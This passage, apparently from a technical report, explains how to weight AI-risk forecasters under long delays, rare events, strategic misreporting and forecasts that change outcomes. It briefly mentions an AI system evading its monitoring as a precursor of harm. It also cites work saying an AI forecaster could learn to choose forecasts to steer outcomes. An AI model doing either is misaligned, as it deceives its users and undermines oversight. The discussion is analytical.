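Under log loss, each copy loses at most ln N more than the best expert on its own rounds, so the total regret across the copies is at most (D + 1) ln N. With quarterly questions and a three-year delay, D is 12 and the combiner needs 13 copies. For three experts, the delay raises the limit from 1.1 to 14.3 under log loss and from 0.55 to 7.1 under the Brier score. The Brier limit then takes 29 quarters, instead of three, to become better than the guarantee for always forecasting 50%.

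No method can do better in the worst case. An adversary can repeat the same forecasts and outcome for D + 1 rounds in a row. The combiner must forecast all of these rounds before seeing any of their outcomes, so every mistake counts D + 1 times. *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2018) proves this for prediction with expert advice.

Ordinary questions can come close to this worst case. Suppose forecasters are asked each quarter whether a serious incident will happen within the next three years. These three-year periods overlap, so a single incident falls within 12 of them. One copy of Bayes' rule would count that incident 12 times, as it does with any correlated questions. With 13 copies, each copy counts it at most once.

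The drawback is that the copies share no data. Korotin and colleagues call the approach theoretically optimal but impractical for this reason. When the combiner makes its 40th quarterly forecast, after almost ten years, 27 outcomes are available, but the copy making that forecast has used only three of them.

If conditions are stable and outcomes are independent, a single copy that uses every outcome as it arrives is much better. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies regret in the worst case but only adds to it when outcomes are random draws from a fixed distribution. In the invented example with a constant rate of 10%, a delay of 12 rounds means 12 extra rounds with equal weights, each with an expected log loss about 0.15 higher than A's. The expected regret relative to A is therefore at most 1.1 + 12 × 0.15 = 2.9,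 compared with the worst-case limit of 14.3.

### Uneven delays

Joulani and colleagues generalised the method of interleaved copies to resolution times that vary, as they usually do for questions about AI. Their algorithm gives each new forecast to any copy that is not waiting for an outcome, and creates a new copy if all of them are waiting. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once. A question that takes 20 years occupies only one copy, so two copies are enough if every other question resolves before the next forecast. The limit for three experts under log loss is then 2.2.

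A year after their paper on interleaved copies, Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, analysed single-copy versions of Hedge and Fixed Share. For losses between 0 and 1, delayed Hedge has a regret of at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8 + η × (sum of all delays)/4.

The last term is new, and it dominates when delays are long. For three experts, 40 quarterly questions and a three-year delay, the bound is 21.5 even with the best learning rate, compared with 4.7 without delay. Always forecasting 50% gives a total Brier loss of 10 on the same questions, so the bound has no practical value in this case.

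Their delayed Fixed Share inserts each late outcome at the round it belongs to, then repeats all the sharing steps since that round. Just before the jump in the invented example, Fixed Share gave A 83% of the weight, B 13% and C 4%. If outcomes arrive 12 rounds late, the combiner applies the sharing step 12 more times to those weights. They become 53%, 25% and 22%, and the forecast is 26% instead of 15%. Giving the old record less influence is sensible because the best expert may have changed during the years without outcomes. If the rate is still 10%, the forecast is 2.6 times the true rate. If the rate has jumped to 60%, the forecast is far too low, but none of the outcomes that could reveal the jump have arrived yet.

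*Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simpler version of Fixed Share that applies each late score directly to the current weights.

Several papers from 2026 turn the delayed problem into an ordinary one without making copies. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, place all forecasts and outcomes on one timeline and process the outcomes in order of arrival. The regret then splits into the regret the algorithm would have on the same losses without delay and a term that depends on how far its forecasts move while outcomes are outstanding. Delay therefore adds little regret if the algorithm changes its forecasts in small steps. Qiu and colleagues obtained their bound for delayed feedback in a similar way, by giving every change in the algorithm's forecast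 a penalty that grows with the number of missing outcomes.

The method of Ryabchenko and colleagues works without advance knowledge of the delays. For forecasts or decisions that vary continuously, its regret over T rounds is of order √T + √(total delay), and it is smaller for strongly curved losses. An additional rule skips outcomes that take exceptionally long. Suppose that of 1,000 outcomes, 990 arrive one round late and ten arrive 500 rounds late. The total delay is 5,990, and its square root is about 77. Skipping the ten slow outcomes reduces the delay term to 10 + √990, or about 41, ignoring constants.

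*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (2026) lets the algorithm fill in missing feedback with guesses, and its bound includes a penalty that depends on how wrong the guesses are. Guessing could help if early signs of an outcome are available. But when every outcome is equally late and an adversary can choose the outcomes freely, no algorithm can achieve better rates than the interleaved copies.

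### Delays that grow without limit

All these bounds become useless if delays keep growing as fast as the record. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this case in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They wanted to learn from smaller computations how to predict the results of computations too large to run.

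Their central example uses a series of fair coins. Before seeing how each coin lands, the forecasters predict it repeatedly: once for the first coin, ten times for the second, 100 times for the third, and so on. The best possible forecast is always 50%, which has a Brier loss of 0.25 per round. A gambler who always gives heads 100% loses either 0 or 1 per round, or 0.5 on average. Suppose the first four coins land tails, heads, tails, heads.

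| Coin | Result | Rounds so far | Gambler's total loss | Total loss of always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Heads | 11 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Tails | 111 | 101 | 27.75 |
| 4 | Heads | 1,111 | 101 | 277.75 |

The latest coin always accounts for at least 90% of the rounds, so one coin landing heads makes up for all the gambler's earlier losses. After the fourth coin, the best possible forecaster has a regret of 177, or 0.16 per round. More rounds don't help, because the gambler takes the lead again whenever a coin lands heads.

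No algorithm can bring its average regret to zero in the long run here if the pool also contains a second gambler, who always gives heads 0%. The combiner falls far behind the first gambler whenever its average forecast for a coin is 50% or less and the coin lands heads, and far behind the second whenever the average is 50% or more and the coin lands tails. To avoid both, its average forecast would have to be on the correct side of 50% for every fair coin. It will therefore fail infinitely often, and each time its regret will be a fixed share of all the rounds so far. Interleaved copies don't solve this. The fourth coin alone needs 1,000 copies, so their regret bound grows as fast as the number of rounds.

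A learning rate that falls over time could give each coin the same influence. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the rate must match how fast the delays grow, and the delays could outgrow any fixed schedule.

A milder version of the problem arises whenever people update a long-range forecast. Suppose an expert estimates the chance that an event will happen before 2040, and does so every month from January 2027 to December 2039. A single outcome then determines the scores of all 156 forecasts. In a total score, that one question counts as much as 156 separate monthly questions, so an expert with extreme views on it could take the lead by luck.

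### Scoring on independent subsequences

Garrabrant and colleagues solve the problem by ignoring most of the forecasts. Their algorithm, EvOp, works as follows:

1. For each pair of forecasters, find a round in which they clearly disagree. Ignore all later rounds until its outcome is known, then look for the next disagreement.
2. Add up the difference between their losses on the selected rounds only. In each of these rounds, give the forecaster under test a small allowance, so that a rival needs a growing lead to discredit it.
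3. Record each forecaster's worst result against any rival.
4. Copy the current forecast of whoever has the best worst result.

In the coin example, this leaves one forecast per coin. After four coins, the gambler has a loss of 2 and the forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of 1. Each new coin widens the gap between them by 0.25 on average, and all coins count equally.

If some forecaster in the pool always gives the best possible forecast, and all the outcomes it predicts eventually become known, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's. The result also holds for forecasters who cover only some of the questions. But it does not apply if every forecaster is imperfect, as all AI forecasters surely are. Garrabrant and colleagues left open how to converge on the best forecaster in such a pool.

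Convergence can also be extremely slow. The bound on the waiting time repeatedly applies two functions in turn, one limiting how long an outcome takes to arrive and the other limiting how long the forecasters take to disagree again. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the required certainty. With the coins, each repetition multiplies the waiting time by about ten, so 20 comparisons take more than 10¹⁹ rounds. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling these bounds weak is an understatement, and they do not regard EvOp as a practical algorithm.

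The principle of comparing forecasters on independent subsequences is still useful. But with quarterly questions and a three-year delay, each pair of experts gets only one comparison every 13 quarters, so ten comparisons take more than 32 years. The interleaved copies use 13 of these subsequences in parallel, which wastes less data but doesn't make overlapping questions independent.

### How little evidence rare events provide

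Even without any delay, a rare event takes a very long time to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 1% a year. One expert says 1% every year and another says 3%. Under log loss, the first expert's average gain on the second is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.03) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0092 a year.

The lead is measured in nats. Under Bayes' rule, each nat multiplies the ratio of the two experts' weights by e, or about 2.7. A 20-to-1 ratio requires a lead of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, which takes about 325 years on average. The table compares other cases in which the first expert is exactly right.

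| True yearly risk | Other expert's forecast | Average gain (nats a year) | Years to a 20-to-1 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.116 | 26 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0092 | 325 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 213 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0009 | 3,300 |

When both the risk and the forecasts are ten times smaller, the wait is more than ten times as long. A better weighting rule can't shorten it much, because the outcomes give little evidence for one forecast over another. The wait is even longer with the Brier score, under which the aggregating algorithm would take more than 3,700 years to give the expert who says 1% a 20-to-1 lead over the one who says 3%.

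In practice, the record will probably consist of years without the event. If these two experts start with equal weights, then after 30 such years the expert who says 1% has 65% of the weight, and the combined forecast has fallen only from 2% to 1.7%. Even if the true risk is 3% a year, there is a 40% chance that 30 years will pass without the event.

Years without a disaster also favour experts who dismiss the risk. If the true risk is 1% a year, an expert who says 0.1% scores better in each of those years than one who says 1%, and there is an even chance that no disaster happens for 69 years. An expert who understates the risk tenfold may therefore have the better record for a whole career.

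Regret stays low throughout because forecasting 3% instead of 1% adds little to the average loss, even though it triples the estimate of expected harm.

### More frequent events

Asking the same question more often adds little evidence about which forecasters are accurate. A yearly risk of 1% is a monthly risk of about 0.08%, and twelve monthly forecasts provide about as much evidence as one yearly forecast.

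Watching more sites helps if they fail independently, so that an incident at one does not make incidents at the others more likely. With 100 such sites, each with a 1% yearly risk, a 20-to-1 lead takes a little over three years, instead of 325 with one site. If all 100 sites run the same AI model and would fail together, they provide no more evidence than a single site.

The combiner could also score forecasts of smaller incidents. If an incident has a 10% chance of happening each month, the combiner needs about 26 months to distinguish an expert who says 10% from one who says 30%. But this approach assumes that skill at forecasting small incidents in the short run carries over to disasters and long-run AI risk, which is a separate empirical question.

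### Precursors

A precursor is an earlier event that makes the later harm more likely, such as an AI system evading its monitoring in ordinary use. Scoring forecasts of precursors provides evidence sooner. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018) studied the benefits of such early signals for online shops in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*. For example, the furthest page a customer has reached in an ebook after one day is an early proxy for whether they will finish it within 90 days.

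Their method separately learns how each book affects the proxy and how the proxy affects the final outcome. The shop can update the first estimate every day. It has to wait 90 days for each outcome to update the second, but it can combine the outcomes of all books. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret grows with the delay plus the number of books, instead of the delay times the number of books. With a delay of 100 rounds and 100 books, the sum is 200 and the product is 10,000.

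The proof requires that a book affect the final outcome only through the proxy. Mann and colleagues used a simulation with 1,000 rounds and a delay of 100 to test what happens when this assumption fails. When a quarter of the proxies were random noise, the method could still beat one that ignored proxies, provided the same item came up many times in a row. When all the proxies were noise, it usually did much worse. A version that corrects for information missing from the proxy did best on two real datasets, one of software project activity and one of marketplace purchases.

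Medical and business researchers often make the same kind of assumption when they estimate the long-term effects of a treatment. According to *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023), they usually assume that the treatment provides no further information about the long-term outcome once the short-term results are known. For AI risk, this assumption would fail if better emergency services reduced the damage from AI incidents without changing how often the precursors occur.

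Using more precursors lowers the chance of missing something important. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommendation method that predicts a long-term result from more than 50 intermediate outcomes. Such predictions still require knowing how the precursors relate to the final outcome. Shops can learn this from past customers, but no such data exist for an AI disaster that has never happened, so experts have to judge the relationship themselves.

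This matters most when the experts disagree about that link. Suppose two experts both give a precursor a 20% chance. One thinks it would lead to disaster half the time, and the other thinks 1% of the time. Their estimates of disaster through this route are 10% and 0.2%, but they will get the same score on the precursor whether or not it occurs.

### Conditional steps

Breaking the risk into steps makes such disagreements explicit. Each expert forecasts the chance of the precursor and then the chance of disaster if the precursor occurs. Suppose the precursor happens in 10% of years, disaster follows in 10% of those cases, and there is no other route to disaster. The total risk is then 1% a year. One expert is right about both steps, while the other says 30% instead of 10% for one of them and so puts the total risk at 3%.

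| Step on which the experts disagree | Average gain (nats a year) | Years to a 20-to-1 lead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the precursor happens | 0.116 | 26 |
| Whether disaster follows | 0.012 | 258 |
| *No steps: only the total forecast counts* | *0.009* | *325* |

Scoring the steps separately therefore saves a lot of time if the experts disagree about the early, frequent step, but very little if they disagree about the last step. It also depends on the chosen steps covering all the important routes to the harm.

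In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find nearer-term questions that are informative about AI risk. They asked experts to build simple networks of forecasting questions, in which each answer changes the probability of later events. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its ultimate question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast this question and the four nearer-term questions that were most informative. Participants can also forecast the ultimate question conditional on each nearer-term event happening or not happening.

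Only one forecast in each of these pairs can ever be scored, because the nearer-term event either happens or doesn't. That forecast can't be scored before 2100 unless extinction happens sooner, and then hardly anyone would be left to score it. An expert who gives extinction a 0% chance will therefore almost certainly never lose weight for it.

The choice of steps can also favour one side. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and concerned forecasters mostly considered different questions informative. The concerned group's top questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Good scores on one group's questions may not convince the other, so a combiner should include questions from both.

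Forecasters can also be scored without waiting for outcomes. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements, so scores are available as soon as everyone has answered. This assumes that the group's judgement is close to the truth, which is hard to check for events that have never happened. If the rest of the group overlooks a danger, a forecaster who recognises it can still score highly by predicting the others' answers well, but the scores provide no evidence that the danger is real.

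## When experts and outcomes react to the forecast

A regret bound compares the combiner with the forecasts that experts submit, which may differ from what they believe. The comparison also uses the outcomes that occur, and a warning about AI may change those by leading people to prevent the harm.

### Experts who want influence

An expert may care more about its weight than about its score. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, a US election-forecasting site that published ratings of pollsters. A pollster with a low rating could lose business as well as influence over the site's forecasts.

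Suppose an expert believes that the chance of an incident is q and reports p. Before rescaling, Bayes' rule multiplies the expert's weight by p after an incident and by 1 − p otherwise. The expected factor is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

This is linear in p, so the best report is 100% if q is above one half and 0% if q is below one half. The meteorologist in Neyman's example who was paid under a bad rule faced the same incentive.

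After rescaling, the best report also depends on the other experts. An expert gains most by moving the combined forecast to the midpoint, in log odds, between its own belief and the others' average, or as close as its weight allows. The table shows this for the first month of the invented example, where each expert believes its usual forecast and assumes the other two are honest.

| Expert | Belief | Others' average | Best report | Expected weight if honest | Expected weight with best report |
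|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% | 0% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 27% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 74% | 44.0% | 44.5% |

A does best to report 0% for a risk that it puts at 10%, though it gains little by doing so. If an incident then happens, A permanently loses all its weight, but an expert who looks only one round ahead ignores that loss. Experts exaggerate more in large pools. For example, an expert with 1% of the weight who puts a risk at 40%, when the others average 33%, does best to report 100%.

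An expert that wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its weight has different incentives. The logarithm of the update factor is minus the log loss, which is strictly proper, so before rescaling the expert does best by reporting its true belief. The same holds for its weight relative to any one rival's. After rescaling, it holds only for experts with too little weight to move the combined forecast. With a third of the weight, C would maximise the expected logarithm of its share by reporting 48%, which is closer to the others' forecasts than its true belief is.

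Forecasters are most tempted to exaggerate when only first place counts. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to forecast one event with a true chance of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by giving a more extreme forecast than theirs, such as 0% or 100%. The winner of a real contest, a 2017 basketball forecasting competition on the data-science site Kaggle, admitted to skewing the submitted predictions.

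### Weighting rules that reward honesty

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that experts who want to maximize their weight before rescaling have no reason to lie if and only if the update factor is itself a proper score. The factor 1 − η × (Brier loss) meets this condition, and experts still have no reason to lie if they collude to raise their total weight. Hedge's factor, exp(−η × loss), does not meet it, so under Brier loss an expert who believes 10% would do best to report 7.4% at η = 0.383, and 1.6% at η = 2, the rate that the aggregating algorithm uses.

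The choice of loss matters more than the details of the update. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that when the loss is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, no natural algorithm has vanishing average regret relative to selfish experts' true beliefs. In the long run, their best randomised rule can lose up to 2.62 times as much as the best expert, whereas a rule could match the best expert if the experts were honest.

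Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that an expert's influence depends on their share of the total weight. On that view, even the factor 1 − η × (Brier loss) gives experts a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose one of three experts believes the chance of an incident is 50% and the other two say 0%. An incident would shrink the other two experts' weights, so a good score would raise the first expert's share more after an incident than after a quiet month. With η = 0.383, the first expert does best to report about 53% instead of 50%.

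Their solution is to compare each expert's loss with the weighted average:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (expert's loss − weighted average loss)].

These weights always sum to one, so they need no rescaling. An expert's new weight falls linearly as its own loss rises. A linear rule rewards the report that minimises expected loss, as *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains, and with a proper loss that report is the expert's honest forecast.

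Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts for two American football seasons of 267 games each. Its regret was almost the same as that of standard multiplicative weights, but Hedge did better than both. Every algorithm received the same forecasts, so the test did not measure how much honesty improves forecasts.

The guarantee covers experts who care only about the next round. Frongillo and colleagues allow experts to care about any future rounds, and show that multiplicative weights with the Brier score already keeps them roughly honest. If a report is more than 4η from what an expert believes, some other report is better for that expert, whatever the rivals do. With three experts and 60 rounds, η would be 0.043, which still allows reports to be off by 17 percentage points, so an expert who believes the probability is 10% could report 0%. Keeping reports within one point would require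 η = 0.0025, but then A would have only 1.6% more weight than C after the first 24 months of the invented example.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first rule with vanishing average regret that makes such forward-looking experts exactly honest. Before each forecast, the rule runs a lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + loss/4. The combiner then follows the expert with the fewest points. Each lottery uses only one expert's loss, so the rule discards most of the evidence.

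| Rule | Experts it keeps honest | Regret bound | Bound for 3 experts, 60 rounds, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm | No guarantee | (ln N)/2 | 0.55, relative to reports |
| Freeman and colleagues | Those who look one round ahead | 2√(T ln N) | 16.2 |
| Frongillo and colleagues | Forward-looking, to within 4η | 2√(10T ln N) | 51.3 |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Forward-looking, exactly | Order √(TN) × log T | No explicit constant |

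Always forecasting 50% guarantees a regret of at most 15 over the same five years of monthly forecasts, so none of the honest rules has a useful bound for a record of that length. Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that any exactly honest rule has regret of at least order √(TN). *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the approach to a combiner who picks several experts each round.

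The results for forward-looking experts also assume that experts regard the events as independent, which is doubtful when many questions concern the same AI system. A more basic limitation is that experts may want something other than weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because the public dislikes being surprised by rain. Someone who wants stricter or looser AI regulation may likewise accept a lower weight next month to move the combined forecast today.

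### A warning that prevents the harm

Suppose only A and C remain in the invented example, with equal weights, and the chance of an incident is 60% a month without safeguards and zero with them. As in the earlier example, protection costs 20 a month and an incident costs 100. Users adopt safeguards whenever the combined forecast exceeds 20%. Under Bayes' rule, the first months might look like this:

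| Month | C's weight | Combined forecast | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | Yes | No incident |
| 2 | 31% | 25% | Yes | No incident |
| 3 | 16% | 18% | No | Incident |
| 4 | 54% | 37% | Yes | No incident |

C correctly warns of what would happen without safeguards. Users respond by adopting safeguards, no incident follows, and C loses weight. After two quiet months, users drop the safeguards and go without them until an incident restores C's influence. In the long run, users have safeguards in 48% of months and suffer incidents in 31%, for an average loss of about 41 a month. Always following C would have reduced that loss to 20.

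The regret bound holds throughout, whatever caused the outcomes, because its proof only multiplies the probabilities that the forecasters gave to the recorded outcomes. The combiner's total log loss never exceeds that of A or C by more than ln 2, or about 0.69. But A and C have the same average log loss on the recorded outcomes, 0.79 a month, even though following A alone would have led to incidents in 60% of months.

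Ordinary regret compares the combiner's loss with the loss it would have had by following one expert while the world kept reacting to the combiner's actual forecasts. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) and *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) both note that this comparison has no natural interpretation when the world reacts. The 2012 paper proposes policy regret, which compares the combiner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed one expert all along and the world had reacted to that expert.

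The combiner's policy regret relative to C grows by about 21 a month indefinitely when measured in costs, but it is negative when measured in log loss. If users had always followed C, C would have said 60% every month, nothing would have happened, and its log loss would have been 0.92 a month. Changing the definition of regret therefore vindicates C's warnings only if the loss also counts the harm.

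No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, an adversary gives every expert a loss of 1 in all later rounds if the algorithm first chose a particular expert. Ordinary regret is then zero because all the experts have the same recorded losses, but policy regret is high because a different first choice would have avoided those losses.

A guarantee is possible if the world reacts only to recent choices. The algorithm then follows the same expert for a block of rounds and updates once per block, so the effects of earlier choices have time to fade. With two experts, 60 months and effects that last only into the next month, Hedge with six-month blocks has a policy regret of at most 27 out of a possible 60. Even this weak guarantee requires following A, and so going without safeguards, for up to six months at a time.

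### When no forecast is correct

In the example, any forecast above 20% prevents incidents and any lower forecast leaves the chance of an incident at 60%, so no single probability can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same dilemma for Covid-19, where a forecast of rising cases can lead to the measures that stop the rise. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative.

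If the chance of an event changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, will match the chance that results from it, according to Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Suppose the chance of an incident falls in a straight line from 60% after a forecast of 0% to zero after a forecast of 100%. The fixed point is then 37.5%. But a forecaster who accounts for this influence and minimises expected Brier loss would forecast 41%, and the chance would then be 35%. Exaggerating the risk lowers the expected loss because it makes incidents rarer and so easier to predict.

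In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scores that keep the error as small as desired, but the stakes then differ enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scores that, in a model with audits, discourages experts from manipulating outcomes through their forecasts.

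An advantage of ordinary regret is that it holds the recorded outcomes fixed, so a forecaster gets no credit for steering them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in one setting where forecasts affect outcomes, average regret vanishes if and only if the average gap between the forecasts and the resulting probabilities vanishes. A forecaster who minimised policy regret under the Brier score would instead learn to say 41%. Steering is a particular concern with AI forecasters. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a model could learn to choose forecasts for their effects even if nobody trained it to, for instance by searching for the forecast with the best expected score.

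### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast avoids the dilemma by stating one probability for each response. C might forecast 60% without safeguards and 5% with them, while A forecasts 10% without and 5% with. The combiner scores only the forecast whose condition occurs. After a quiet month with safeguards, both weights shrink by the same factor because both gave 5%, so C loses no weight relative to A. If the two start with equal weights, the combined forecast without safeguards stays at 35% and users keep their protection.

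But as long as users keep the safeguards, no outcome can show whether A or C is right about the danger. If A is right, safeguards lower the chance of an incident only from 10% to 5%, so users pay 20 a month to avoid an expected loss of 5 and may never find out.

Conditioning a forecast on a stated response works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through that response. A public warning that also alerted attackers to a weakness would violate this requirement. Boeken and colleagues show that when the requirement isn't met, a correct conditional forecast may not exist unless further assumptions hold.

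Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new way to cheat. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker chooses whichever of two options has the higher forecast of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to choose the first option and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for the first option and 25% for the second has an expected loss of only 0.19, because the decision-maker chooses the second option and the false forecast for the first is never scored. An expert on AI risk could likewise overstate the danger without safeguards, so that users adopt them and the outcome becomes easy to predict.

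Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't prevent this in general, even when a correct conditional forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Weights that sum to one create a similar contest, since an easier question improves every expert's score.

Another remedy is to choose the response partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the response that occurred. If users went without safeguards in a random 5% of months, scores from those months would count 20 times as much. Experts would then do best by giving honest forecasts both with and without safeguards. However, if C is right, it takes about four unprotected months for Bayes' rule to give C a 20-to-1 lead over A, which means nearly seven years at this rate. Few people would agree to go without safeguards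 against a serious harm.

Comparing organisations that adopt safeguards with those that don't could provide some of the same evidence. But organisations may adopt safeguards because they face more danger, and a simple comparison would then make the safeguards look less useful than they are.

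## Does weighting by record beat a simple average?

Averaging the experts' forecasts requires no record of their past performance. Regret bounds don't show that weighting by record beats a simple average, because they compare the combiner with individual experts, and an average often beats every expert in its pool. The evidence has to come from fields where people have tried both methods.

### The forecast combination puzzle

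*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. More sophisticated weights should do better when there are enough data, but in practice they often do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In M4, a large competition between forecasting methods, a simple average came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

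The usual explanation is that nobody knows the best weights. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to calculate the weights that minimise the expected squared error, given the size of each expert's errors and the correlations between them. But anyone combining forecasts has to estimate these quantities from a limited record, and mistakes in the estimates can add more error to the combined forecast than the best weights would remove.

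Suppose two experts forecast the number of AI incidents each month. Neither is biased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 12 incidents. The equal average has an expected squared error of (100 + 144)/4 = 61.0. The best weights, 59% and 41%, reduce it only to 59.0. A combiner who doesn't know these weights can use the ones that would have done best over the past n months. With N experts, the expected squared error is then the best possible figure multiplied by

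1 + (N − 1)/(n − N).

| Standard deviation of the experts' errors | Equal weights | Best weights | Estimated from 24 months | Estimated from 60 months | Months until estimated weights win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 32 |
| 10 and 20 | 125.0 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 4 |
| Five experts with 10, five with 12 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 278 |

When one expert's errors are twice as large as the other's, four months of records are enough for weighting to beat a simple average. With ten experts of similar skill, it takes 23 years. These figures also hold only if skill stays constant. If it changes, even a precise estimate describes only past skill.

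Multiplicative weights with a low learning rate are less affected by estimation error, but the basic versions are designed to match the best single expert, who may be less accurate than a simple average of the forecasts.

### Electricity demand

Electricity companies have nearly ideal conditions for learning weights, with a new outcome every day and many years of data. In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012) tested several rules on demand in France and Slovakia. The French pool had 24 statistical models, some of which made no forecasts in seasons or on days for which they were unsuitable. Each day at noon, the combiner forecast demand for the next 48 half-hours, for 320 days between September 2007 and August 2008. The Slovak pool had 35 models and covered one hour a day for three years.

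The table shows the typical error (root mean square). For the learned rules, the combiner always used the settings that had worked best so far.

| Method | France (GW) | Slovakia (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.724 | 31.1 |
| Best single expert, chosen in hindsight | 0.782 | 30.4 |
| Best fixed mixture, chosen in hindsight | 0.683 | 29.2 |
| Exponential weights | 0.724 | 30.7 |
| Exponential weights, gradient version | 0.640 | 28.4 |
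| Fixed Share | 0.658 | 27.8 |
| Fixed Share, gradient version | 0.623 | 28.5 |

Ordinary exponential weights, the type that Hedge uses, did no better than the simple average in France. With a high learning rate, their error rose to 0.784, close to that of the best single expert. That expert did worse than the simple average, partly because the specialised models were more active when demand was hard to predict.

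The gradient version rewards experts whose forecasts move the combined forecast towards the outcome. Suppose the combined forecast is 50 GW and demand turns out to be 55. An expert who said 60 then gains more weight than one who said exactly 55, because the combined forecast was too low and the higher number raises it more. This moves the weights towards the best mixture of experts instead of the best single expert, and accounts for most of the French gain.

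The best expert also kept changing. In France, switching experts 50 times, with the sequence chosen in hindsight, would have given an error of only 0.534. The gradient version of Fixed Share achieved some of this improvement, with an error 14% lower than that of equal weights. The whole gain came from weighting, since the combiner didn't recalibrate the forecasts or remove any model from the pool.

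The learning rates (η) that worked were far higher than those derived from worst-case regret bounds. At the theoretical rates, the weights hardly moved, and the French error was the same as for the simple average. Devaine and colleagues left out 46 days, mostly around public holidays and the winter break, so the French test provides little evidence about abrupt disruptions.

### Covid-19 cases and deaths

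Each week, the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams for each state, one to four weeks ahead. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compared equal weights with weights learned from the previous 12 weeks. The learned version kept the ten forecasters with the best recent scores and made each one's weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative error). This is Hedge's formula with a sliding window, where θ is the learning rate. The Hub re-estimated θ every week.

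Learned weights forecast both COVID-19 cases and deaths better than the equally weighted median until April 2021, while Ray and colleagues were developing their methods. The researchers then stopped changing the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Learned weights were still better for deaths but were worse for cases, by an average of 2,000 to 2,400 weekly cases on the scoring measure. In a parallel test on 32 European countries, they were worse for both.

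The best forecaster of cases changed within weeks. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. Its learned weight began to rise just as the wave was about to peak. The model kept predicting growth and soon had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

A few forecasters predicted deaths well throughout, so they received more of the learned weight. Deaths are easier to predict because they follow cases, which gives forecasters some warning before the trend in deaths changes.

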